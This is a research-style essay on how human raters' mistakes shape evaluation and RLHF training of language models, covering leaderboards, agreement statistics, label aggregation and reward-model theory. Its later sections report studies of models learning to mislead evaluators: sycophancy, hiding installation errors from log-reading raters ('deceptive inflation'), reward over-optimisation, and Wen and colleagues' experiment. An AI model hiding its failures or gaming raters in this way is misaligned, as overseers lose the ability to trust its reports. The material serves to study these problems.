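Experts can also be more precise about what is wrong. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists assess a model's answers about their own papers. One answer described how engineers tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. A model developer noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. The scientist also found it incomplete, but recognised that it misrepresented the sequence of tests, an error that someone who didn't know what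 the tests were could hardly notice.

### What the proposed corrections achieve

Better instructions seem to direct raters' attention. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores from people who had first checked for specific errors were more closely related to almost every kind of error than scores from people who had not. This shows that checking first changed what raters took into account, but not that it helped them find more real errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave ten scientists a list of 20 error patterns, which appeared to help them notice invented details and faulty citations they had overlooked. The study had no comparison group, and the scientists were judging answers about their own papers, so they had knowledge that a layperson using the list would lack.

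Raters could get some of that knowledge by looking up sources. Hosking and colleagues asked their error annotators to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the annotators still missed most factual errors, perhaps because they had too little time. They were paid £0.60 for each pair of outputs, at a median rate above £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read two texts and look for seven kinds of error in each. The study therefore tested the effect of asking people to look things up, which may differ from the effect of actually doing so. In the Skywork comparison, annotators with search engines and language models produced more useful labels, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of search from that of the models. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) recommends giving AI judges access to the documents that a reply cites.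 It notes that people may already be able to open these documents, though raters with only three minutes may notice the citations without opening any.

Scoring truth and style separately only partly solves the problem, because a rater's general impression can affect both scores. Hosking and colleagues tested this by showing raters some outputs that the model had written for a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less factually true. Raters correctly marked these outputs down for relevance, but they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. The lay raters in the experiment by Chi and colleagues missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement even though the checklist asked about each behaviour separately. Separate scores do at least show developers when a popular reply has a known factual problem. But if Google's contractors had scored layout and accuracy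 separately, the accuracy score could still have been a guess influenced by the layout score.

Style-adjusted scoring works on the votes after people have cast them. Public leaderboards known as arenas show users two anonymous replies and rank models by the votes. The ordinary method, the Bradley–Terry model, estimates a strength for each AI model so that the difference between two strengths predicts how often one beats the other. The adjusted version adds terms for differences in style:

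log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + (weight × difference in length) + (weight × difference in bold text) + …

Fitting this model to the votes produces the strengths and the weights, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone. According to Huang and colleagues, the large public leaderboard Arena.ai has shown a style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. In their own first round of voting, NVIDIA's version of the assistant scored 1,182, and the best version trained by an AI agent scored 1,161. Adjusting for length and formatting narrowed the gap to one point, 1,095 to 1,094.

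The largest effects on rankings come from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one model from the French company Mistral from third place to 24th. Adjusting for length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary as well moved 36 models by at least ten places. The effect on any single vote is modest. In the full analysis, a typical difference in the use of bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, so the reply with more bold text would win an otherwise even contest about 53% of the time. Effects of this size can still change the rankings because many models on the leaderboard are close together.

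The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily a better measure of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one tracked capability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side. The formula removes the average effect of length, whether the extra words are padding or make the answer more complete. In *RSI Arena*, the median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek's agent grew from 61 tokens, or perhaps 45 words, to 508 tokens after the agent saw people's votes. The model's adjusted deficit against NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35. Forty-five words are often too few to answer a question properly, so much of the gain may be real, but the adjustment can't show how much.

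These leaderboards also don't adjust for assertiveness, the feature most closely tied to missed factual errors in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. If a confident false reply and a cautious true one had the same length and number of headings, the adjustment would not change the vote between them.

Developers could instead change the writing, so that a reply sounds confident only when the model is likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting the cases in which the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, participants estimated the model's accuracy better and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But they didn't answer more of the exam questions correctly themselves. Hedging can warn raters that an answer is doubtful, but raters who don't know the subject still have to find the right one.

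## Judging the quality of labels without an answer key

Developers use human raters mostly for tasks whose right answers they don't have, so they can't measure each rater's accuracy by counting mistakes on every task. Instead, they use three controls that require few right answers or none. They hide questions with known answers among the real tasks, have several people rate the same output and measure how often they agree, and send disputed cases to a senior rater.

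Published studies often don't report how they checked the quality of their human ratings. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long machine-written texts. Only 22% described a procedure for ensuring the quality of the judgements, 46% reported how much the judges agreed, and about 30% explained how disagreements were resolved. Some teams may have run checks that they didn't report.

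### Seeded questions

A seeded question is a task whose answer the developer knows, mixed in with ordinary tasks so that raters can't tell it apart. Suppose a developer seeds 100 replies about tax, 50 correct and 50 wrong. A rater who approves 45 of the correct replies and 10 of the wrong ones has rejected 10% of the good replies and approved 20% of the bad ones. The developer can use these rates to retrain or remove weak raters, or to give strong ones more weight. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), a review of methods from medical statistics, describes comparison with an error-free standard as the ideal way to measure such errors. It also cites a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined standard.

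Seeding works if the answer key is right, which isn't always true even of published benchmarks, and if raters don't take extra care with seeds they recognise. It also takes a fair number of seeds to estimate a rater's accuracy precisely. *HPSv3* required annotators to match the reference on 16 of 20 pairs, but someone who scores exactly 16 could plausibly have a long-run accuracy from 56% to 94%.

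Seeds must also resemble the rest of the work, which is a harder condition to meet. A question can become a seed only after somebody has established its answer, so seeds test raters only on items that someone could already check. A rater might score 97% on seeds about dates and word counts and still approve most of the confident false claims about case law. If the developer has no answer key for the case law, the rater's score will not reveal these mistakes.

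Developers can make seeds (test items with known answers) for harder questions by putting more work into each one. A lawyer could take two weeks to find every law that one company broke, and the developer could then test hundreds of raters on the same records. Old cases whose outcomes are now known can also serve as seeds. Developers can also plant errors, for example by changing the dose in a reply that a doctor has verified. However, planted errors are limited to those the designer thought of, and they may be easier to spot than the errors a model makes by itself. None of these methods produces seeds for questions that nobody can yet answer.

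### Agreement between raters

Without a key, a developer can still have two people rate the same replies and count how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who approve nearly everything will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters, A and B, each approve 80 of 100 answers, as follows:

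| | B approves | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A approves | 70 | 10 |
| A rejects | 10 | 10 |

Suppose two raters each approve 80 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 80, so observed agreement is 0.80. If each had approved 80% of answers at random, they would be expected to both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the 80% agreement could have come from raters approving answers at random without reading them.

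Walter and Irwig point out that kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on how common each answer is, even if the raters' error rates stay the same. If two raters are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, they agree on 82% of replies regardless of how many are good. But kappa is 0.64 when half of the replies are good and only 0.25 when 95% are. A developer whose model improves may therefore see kappa drop and wrongly conclude that its raters have become careless.

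Real data show the same effect. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified political texts and used Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows more than two raters, to measure their agreement. For one topic they agreed on 90% of the texts, but alpha was only 0.37, partly because few texts concerned that topic. For another they agreed on 88%, and alpha was 0.73. Raw agreement and the chance-corrected figure are both easier to interpret alongside the share of positive labels.

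### Senior raters

In adjudication, a senior rater settles the cases on which other raters disagree. This relies on the senior rater being right more often than the raters they overrule, and on mistakes causing disagreements. If three raters all approve the same false claim, the case usually doesn't reach the senior rater.

Developers may also use a senior rater's answers as a key for scoring everyone else. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician's diagnosis is always right, because this biases the estimated error rates of other people. If a senior and a junior rater are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on 82%, so the junior appears to be only 82% accurate. If the junior instead made exactly the same mistakes as the senior, the junior would appear to be 100% accurate.

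In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks as expressing emotion, a judgement of someone's conduct, or an appreciation of things. They treated one senior researcher's labels for 440 sentences as the gold standard. The students didn't reach high agreement, while language models did best when compared with the senior researcher. This suggests that models can reproduce one expert's reading of a subjective category, but it doesn't show that a second expert would have read the sentences the same way.

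### Agreement without correctness

Measurement researchers distinguish between reliability, whether repeated measurements give the same result, and validity, whether they measure the right thing. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of classifying texts by counting a keyword. Anyone can replicate the count exactly, but it may be a poor measure of the intended concept. Similarly, raters told to approve every reply that cites a source would agree almost perfectly, but they would also approve replies that their sources don't support.

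Agreement between raters can't distinguish good raters from terrible ones. If two raters err independently and are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. They would also agree on 82% if each were right on only 10%. Nobody is that bad at ordinary tasks, but a set of convincing false replies could make competent people wrong most of the time.

The same problem affects majority voting. If three independent raters are each right with probability p, a majority of them is right with probability

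p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

where the first term covers the case in which all three are right and the second covers the three ways in which exactly two are. An individual accuracy of 0.7 gives a majority accuracy of 0.784. On deceptive items, where each rater's accuracy is only 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352, which is worse than one rater alone. Adding raters widens the gap. With nine raters, majority accuracy rises to about 0.90 on the ordinary items and falls to about 0.27 on the deceptive ones.

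Majority voting can raise overall accuracy while making the labels on deceptive items worse. In a batch with 90 ordinary items and 10 deceptive ones, single raters would be right 67% of the time and a majority of three 74% of the time. A developer who saw only these averages would miss the decline on the deceptive items.

In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers caught about one in eleven of the factual errors in assertively written outputs. If three such workers judged each output independently, a majority would catch only about one in 43. Rejecting an output whenever any worker objects would catch about a quarter of the errors, but one careless worker could then cause a good output to be rejected.

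Adjudication doesn't solve the problem of deceptive items either. If three independent raters are each right 40% of the time, they are unanimous 28% of the time, and 77% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. Paying raters to match their colleagues would give them even less reason to dissent. Some payment schemes instead try to reward truthful reports without an answer key.

### Estimating error rates without the right answers

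A majority vote gives every rater equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each rater's accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. They applied it to five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

The model starts from the assumption that each item has a true label which nobody has observed. Each rater has a table of error rates, with a row for each true label and a column for each label the rater might give. For approving or rejecting replies, rater A's table might be:

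| | A approves | A rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reply is correct | 90% | 10% |
| Reply is wrong | 10% | 90% |

The likely true labels could be calculated from the ratings if the tables were known, and the tables could be filled in by counting, as with seeded questions, if the true labels were known. Since both are unknown, the method alternates between estimating them. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, then fills in each rater's table and estimates how common each label is. Next, it uses the tables to calculate how probable each true label is for every item. It fills in the tables again with these probabilities and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing noticeably. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure.

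As Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out, the calculation for one item multiplies the raters' entries together:

probability that the true label is k ∝ share of items with label k × P(A's rating if k is true) × P(B's rating if k is true) × …

Suppose that half of the replies are correct and that raters B and C are much weaker than A, each approving 60% of correct replies and 40% of wrong ones. A rejects a reply that B and C approve. The probability of these ratings is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the reply is correct and 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if it is wrong. The second figure is four times the first, so the reply has an 80% probability of being wrong, even though most of the raters approved it. The model can therefore label a reply wrong when only one engineer noticed the crash, provided that ratings on other items have shown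 that engineer to be reliable.

The ratings alone can't establish that raters are usually right. The model would fit the data equally well if it swapped good raters with bad ones and correct replies with wrong ones. Starting from the majority vote in effect assumes that most raters are right on most items. Pullin and colleagues build a mild form of this assumption into their software, where the default prior is that a rater picks the right category about 60% of the time.

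### When raters make the same mistake

Multiplying the entries is valid only if raters err independently given the truth. This means B must be no more likely to approve a wrong reply that A approved than a wrong reply that A rejected. Persuasive wording breaks this condition, because an assured tone that misleads one rater tends to mislead the others. A mistake that many raters make in the same direction is called a systematic rater error, and collecting more ratings doesn't average it out.

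Shared errors can make agreement among raters much less reliable. Suppose that half of the replies are correct, and that three raters each approve 90% of correct replies and 20% of wrong ones. If they err independently, all three approve 72.9% of the correct replies but only 0.8% of the wrong ones, so about 1% of their unanimous approvals are mistaken. Now suppose that all three approve the same 20% of wrong replies because those replies sound confident, while their errors on correct replies remain independent. More than 21% of their unanimous approvals are then mistaken, even though each rater's individual error rates are unchanged.

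The tables can also be wrong. If two raters share a misconception and the third knows better, the method may treat the agreement between the first two as a sign of accuracy and give the third less weight. Walter and Irwig describe a possible example. Three experienced readers checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The model estimated that readers 1 and 3 each missed about a quarter of the true cases, while reader 2 missed 36% and raised more false alarms. Reader 2 may have been less accurate or used different criteria, but Walter and Irwig note that the results would also fit correlated errors by readers 1 and 3.

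Three sets of ratings aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. With three readers and a yes-or-no label, there are eight possible patterns of ratings, and their frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, two error rates for each reader and the share of men with the condition, so no information is left to test the assumption of independence. With a fourth reader, there would be fifteen numbers for nine unknowns, enough for some test of fit. But three was the most common number of annotators in the papers that Mei and colleagues read. No number of raters would expose a false reply that everyone approves, because its ratings would look the same as those of a true one.

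Knowing each rater's accuracy isn't enough to combine their labels correctly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI annotators, two of which share much of their training data and prompt wording. Assuming that the three make errors independently produces the opposite label from the correct calculation, even when both calculations use the true error rates.

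Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of dependence among nine language models. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli converted the average correlation between their errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

On the main dataset, nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% for independent judges of similar accuracy. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, while a simple majority scored 72.0%. On the three other datasets, Dawid–Skene did slightly better than the majority on one and made almost no difference on two.

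Human labels seem to be more independent of each other than model labels. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth roughly 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But in these datasets, the majority view of 100 people was counted as correct, so a mistake that most of them shared would be too. The estimate therefore can't measure how independent people are when a text misleads most of them.

### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

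Some questions have more than one defensible answer, so disagreement doesn't always mean that a rater is wrong. Forcing raters to agree on such questions hides useful information. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) relays the argument that, because language is rich and varied, the highest possible agreement may be the wrong goal.

In an opinion article for Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer approves the answer because its facts are right, and another rejects it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. Another vote would produce a label, but the organisation would still have to decide whether answers must be complete.

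Nakamura and colleagues tested how much disagreement comes from ambiguity. For each of 14 published political science studies, they took 100 texts and a yes-or-no question, such as whether a World Bank loan condition concerns fiscal policy. The three of them, all PhD students, answered separately without discussing hard cases. Thirteen language models received the same instructions. They also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom classified 20 texts from one study, and five subject experts, who did the same for two of the studies. Those 20 texts were the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. For the two studies with experts, pairs within each group gave the same answer this often:

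| Group | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 93% | 60% |
| PhD students | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The team's choice of texts partly explains why agreement fell among models, but not why it fell among experts. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 60% agreement is poor for experts with doctorates in the field. The evidence is limited to 20 texts in each column and two or three experts per study, but it suggests that expertise didn't remove whatever made these texts hard.

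The crowd workers' results show why an agreement rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. They agreed with one another 60% of the time on texts that the experts found easy, which suggests inattention or misunderstanding, whereas the same rate among experts on the texts that divided them suggests ambiguity.

Some of the ambiguity came from the instructions. The team studying the advice that US presidents received during Cold War crises wrote clearer definitions and added rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Clear criteria, including written rubrics, can also raise agreement on model replies, but a clear rule may still be wrong. If Tallam's reviewers had a rule to check only the stated facts, they would all approve the answer that omitted the deadline.

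Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with a human label shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. This is reasonable for deciding whether a text is about fiscal policy, but less convincing for a medicine dose, which someone could look up in a reference book. Giving a few raters more time and sources is one way to tell ambiguity from missing knowledge. If careful experts then agree, the original disagreement probably came from missing knowledge. Otherwise, the question or the instructions may be ambiguous.

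When some replies remain ambiguous, a developer can report a range for the pass rate instead of forcing a verdict on each one. Suppose raters clearly approve 70 of 100 replies, clearly reject 10, and find the other 20 defensible either way. Counting all 20 as failures gives a pass rate of 70%, and counting them all as passes gives 90%. Nakamura and colleagues propose such bounds and advise treating doubtful cases as ambiguous, since missing an ambiguous case makes the range too narrow. In the basic version, they assume the labels on the clear cases are correct. If a reply made a confident false claim that fooled every rater, it would be among the 70 clear approvals, and the true pass rate could be below 70%.

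## What training does with raters' mistakes

Even after quality control, some false replies have every rater's approval, and these enter the training data as good examples. What the model learns from them depends on how the reward model converts labels into scores and how strongly the last stage of training optimizes for high scores.

### How a reward model learns from labels

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that leaderboards use to rank models by votes. Here it gives each reply a reward, and the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

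P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

This is the logistic function. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time, a reply whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. Adding 10 to every reward would not change these percentages.

To fit the reward model, a training program goes through the labels and calculates how probable the model considered each rater's actual choice. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the rater's choice a 90% chance, the penalty is 0.11, and if it gave it 10%, the penalty is 2.30. The program adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. When many raters judge the same pair, the total is lowest if the predicted probability matches their votes, which makes the difference in reward

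lead of A over B = ln(share of labels for A / share of labels for B).

A real reward model only approximates this, because it has to fit thousands of different pairs at once. But the formula has no term for which reply is correct.

Suppose two replies answer a question about tax. The right answer is plainly written and the wrong one is more fluent. Raters who can check the rule always choose the right answer. The others go by the writing and choose it only 30% of the time. If a share c of the raters can check, then

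share of labels for the right answer = c + 0.3 × (1 − c).

If 40% of raters can check, the right answer wins 58% of the labels and leads by 0.32 in reward. If only 20% can, it wins 44% and trails by 0.24. The two answers tie when about 29% of raters can check. A more persuasive wrong answer raises that threshold. If raters who couldn't check chose the right answer only 10% of the time, the threshold would be 44%.

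As with majority votes on deceptive items, more labels don't change the order. They only make the pipeline more certain of the wrong answer.

Random mistakes, by contrast, can shrink the better reply's lead without reversing it. Suppose careful raters would choose the better of two replies 80% of the time, which is a lead of 1.39, but 30% of labels come from people who click at random. The better reply then wins 71% of labels and leads by 0.90. Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of this smaller lead. Random error can still do harm if it affects some qualities more than others. If raters guess about a dose but can all see the headings, their labels will weaken the reward for the right dose and leave the reward for headings intact.

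*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites some of the training methods researchers have proposed for noisy or corrupted preference labels. But if 56% of the labels favour the wrong tax answer, they look the same as they would if that answer were right and 56% of raters had preferred it. To correct the error, a method needs other information, such as a few labels from people who checked the answers.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result about sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's belief even when it is false. They compare replies that agree with a false belief with replies that correct it, assuming unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to fit any preferences, and raters whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these conditions, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when the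 raters' log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive on average.

Average reward depends on average log-odds, which can favor corrections even when an agreeing reply wins most comparisons. Suppose the agreeing reply beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but beats a tenth, unusually clear one only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so the corrections get the higher average reward. A few corrections that raters find overwhelmingly convincing can therefore outweigh many that they slightly dislike.

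### How optimisation enlarges a small error

The last stage of training pushes the model towards replies with high rewards while penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira and colleagues use a standard formula for the ideal result:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard training pushes. Suppose the model starts by giving the right and wrong tax answers equally often. The table shows how often it would give the right answer after training:

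| Pressure (β) | 40% of raters can check | 20% of raters can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 44% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 96% | 8% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. At β = 10, it gives the wrong answer 92% of the time, although only 56% of labels favoured it. The same process is useful in the other column, where a narrow majority of labels favoured the right answer and the model gives it almost every time.

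The effect of bad labels also depends on how accurate the model was before training. If it gave the right answer 99% of the time, the same bad labels would reduce this to about 97% at β = 5 and 90% at β = 10. Rater errors therefore do the most damage on questions where the model's answers varied before training, and raters may find many of those questions hard too.

Strong optimisation can also go wrong when the raters are right. A reward model learns from a limited set of examples and may give a very high score to something unlike any of them. Suppose a model is right half the time, and the reward model gives every right answer a score of 1 and nearly every wrong answer 0. By mistake, it gives one wrong answer in a hundred a 3. The same formula produces these results:

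| Pressure (β) | Average reward | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 60% |
| 3 | 2.58 | 20% |

In reward over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues studied in 2022, the reward keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists some earlier examples of models exploiting a flawed reward. One model, trained to maximise an automatic score for summaries, produced barely readable summaries. Another, trained with a reward model based on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, wrote longer replies of lower quality.

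People can catch an unreadable summary by reading a few outputs. The developer can then collect labels on such outputs and retrain the reward model, or stop training earlier. Neither fix works well on the fluent tax answer, because similar raters would approve it again and the reward model would correctly predict their choices.

### Raters who see only part of the work

In the tax example, raters see the whole reply but can't judge it. When an AI agent works on a computer, raters may not see everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what standard RLHF learns from a person who sees only part of an agent's work and has to guess the rest.

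In their model, the person forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. The person's choices still follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but with believed values in place of true ones. Ordinary RLHF does not account for this difference, so it trains the agent to make its work look as good as possible to the person.

One of their examples is an agent that has to install a driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. The rater sees only a log. The agent can try to install CUDA with error messages visible, try with them hidden, or skip the installation. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the installation could have failed with its error hidden, or the agent could have skipped it.

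Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4, and skipping 0. When the log is silent, the rater believes there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent skipped the task, so silence is worth 0.2 × −4 = −0.8 to the rater. The average values are then:

| What the agent does | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
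|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Tries and hides errors | 1 | 2.6 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.8 |

The best behaviour is to attempt the task and show any errors, but RLHF would teach the agent to hide them. If the rater thought that a log with no errors meant a hidden failure more than half the time, hiding errors would look worse than showing them, and RLHF would teach the right behaviour.

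Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The agent's behaviour looks better to the person than the truly best behaviour does, and it makes the person overestimate its value by more. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

Lang and colleagues also define overjustification, in which the agent does worse work to stop the rater from underestimating it. Suppose an installation always succeeds and is worth 6 if the log stays short, but only 5 if the agent fills the log with details the rater would rather not read. A suspicious rater thinks a short log is as likely to mean that the agent skipped the task as that it succeeded, so the short log looks worth only 3. RLHF would then teach the agent to write the long log. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough and leaves no time to discuss what to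 do next.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem states that when the behaviour that looks best to the person isn't the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best behaviour. The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that the person's choices follow the formula, and that the same events always produce the same log. Real people don't choose so regularly, but Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

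The theorem doesn't predict how often this happens. Partial information does no harm if the best work also looks best, as it would with a suitably sceptical rater in the CUDA example. In simulations with an artificial rater, the agent stopped hiding errors when the rater's suspicion reached the calculated threshold. That confirms the mathematics, but it is not evidence about real raters or language models.

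The problem would also disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it. Such a rater could give correct feedback without looking at the log, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Even a good estimate of the agent's behavior can go out of date during training. A rater who has seen few hidden failures may reasonably trust a log that shows no failure, and the agent can then get better ratings by hiding more of them.

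### Modelling what raters believe

One possible correction is to find out what the rater believed and interpret the label accordingly. Suppose a robot holds its hand in front of a ball, and a rater praises it because they think it grasped the ball. The praise is good evidence that the rater values grasping, so training should reward grasping. Standard RLHF instead rewards the robot for holding its hand in front of the ball.

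Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated versions of their installation tasks and gave the learning algorithm the artificial rater's exact beliefs. Standard RLHF did not learn the best behaviour in any of them. The corrected method learned it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck.

The fourth failed because some values stay ambiguous even with perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had chosen to hide errors, so the labels show only the average value of success with and without errors hidden. They would fit a person who doesn't care whether errors are hidden, but also one who greatly values success with errors hidden. An algorithm that used the second interpretation would again teach the agent to hide errors.

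Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the idea for cases in which people see everything but don't understand it. Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of computer states, so Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether code is valid, simple or vulnerable to attack. In their model, a person scores an output by adding up the features they believe it has, each weighted by how much they value that feature.

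One flaw that a reviewer notices is enough to correct the score for a similar flaw they missed. Suppose a reviewer gives a score of 1 to a valid piece of code without noticing that it contains a security hole. The score shows that valid code is worth 1 to the reviewer, but not how they value security holes. A reward function that added points for holes would fit the score equally well. If the reviewer then spots a hole in another valid piece of code and gives it −4, a hole must be worth −5, and the first piece should also have scored −4.

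This works only under fairly demanding conditions. The reviewer must sometimes notice each kind of fault, or the labels contain no information about how bad it is. Somebody must also know that the first piece of code contained a hole that the reviewer missed, and in practice anyone who knew this could correct the label.

Lang and Forré suggest that a very capable AI model could supply the missing knowledge. Such a model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, and they hope these numbers capture the features people care about. A second version of the model would imitate a human rater's understanding. It could be the same model prompted to think like a typical evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. A program would learn weights that predict human scores from the second version's numbers, then apply those weights to the full model's numbers.

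They have not tested this proposal, and they call imitating human beliefs its most speculative part. If the imitation detects a security hole that real reviewers miss, the program will treat their approval as evidence that they don't mind security holes. If the full model doesn't detect the hole either, the correction can't work. An exact model of human beliefs may not be necessary, since Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. But it is hard to see how a developer would confirm that a model met this condition without checking some outputs independently.

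### Wen's experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to find. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters.

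For question answering, the team trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on votes from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward was meant to imitate the quick tests that people write themselves, and it correlated with human verdicts almost as well as those verdicts did with each other.

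The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The table shows how often they were wrong overall, and how often they approved outputs on problems that both versions of the model got wrong:

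| Task | Evaluation errors before RLHF | Evaluation errors after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. Guessing between two possible answers would be wrong half the time, so evaluators of the first model did worse than chance after RLHF. They don't seem to have become lazier. The readers used their full three minutes on outputs from both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after it.

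The study covered only two tasks, its evaluators made yes-or-no judgements under tight time limits, and its programming result depends on ten students. It also didn't vary how capable the evaluators were, so it can't show how much they would have benefited from more time or expertise.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for question answering were never given the passage. The model in training was given only a short opening section, less than a tenth of an average passage. When they had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The model in training could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models had no good way to recognise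 one.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy hardly improved. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from access to the full passage.

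They did not repeat the human evaluation, the training with the task-specific reward, or the programming experiment. In programming, they found a milder version of the same problem, with roughly a third of the prompts cut short. They say Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was an intended part of the design, since human evaluation is limited too, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention this.

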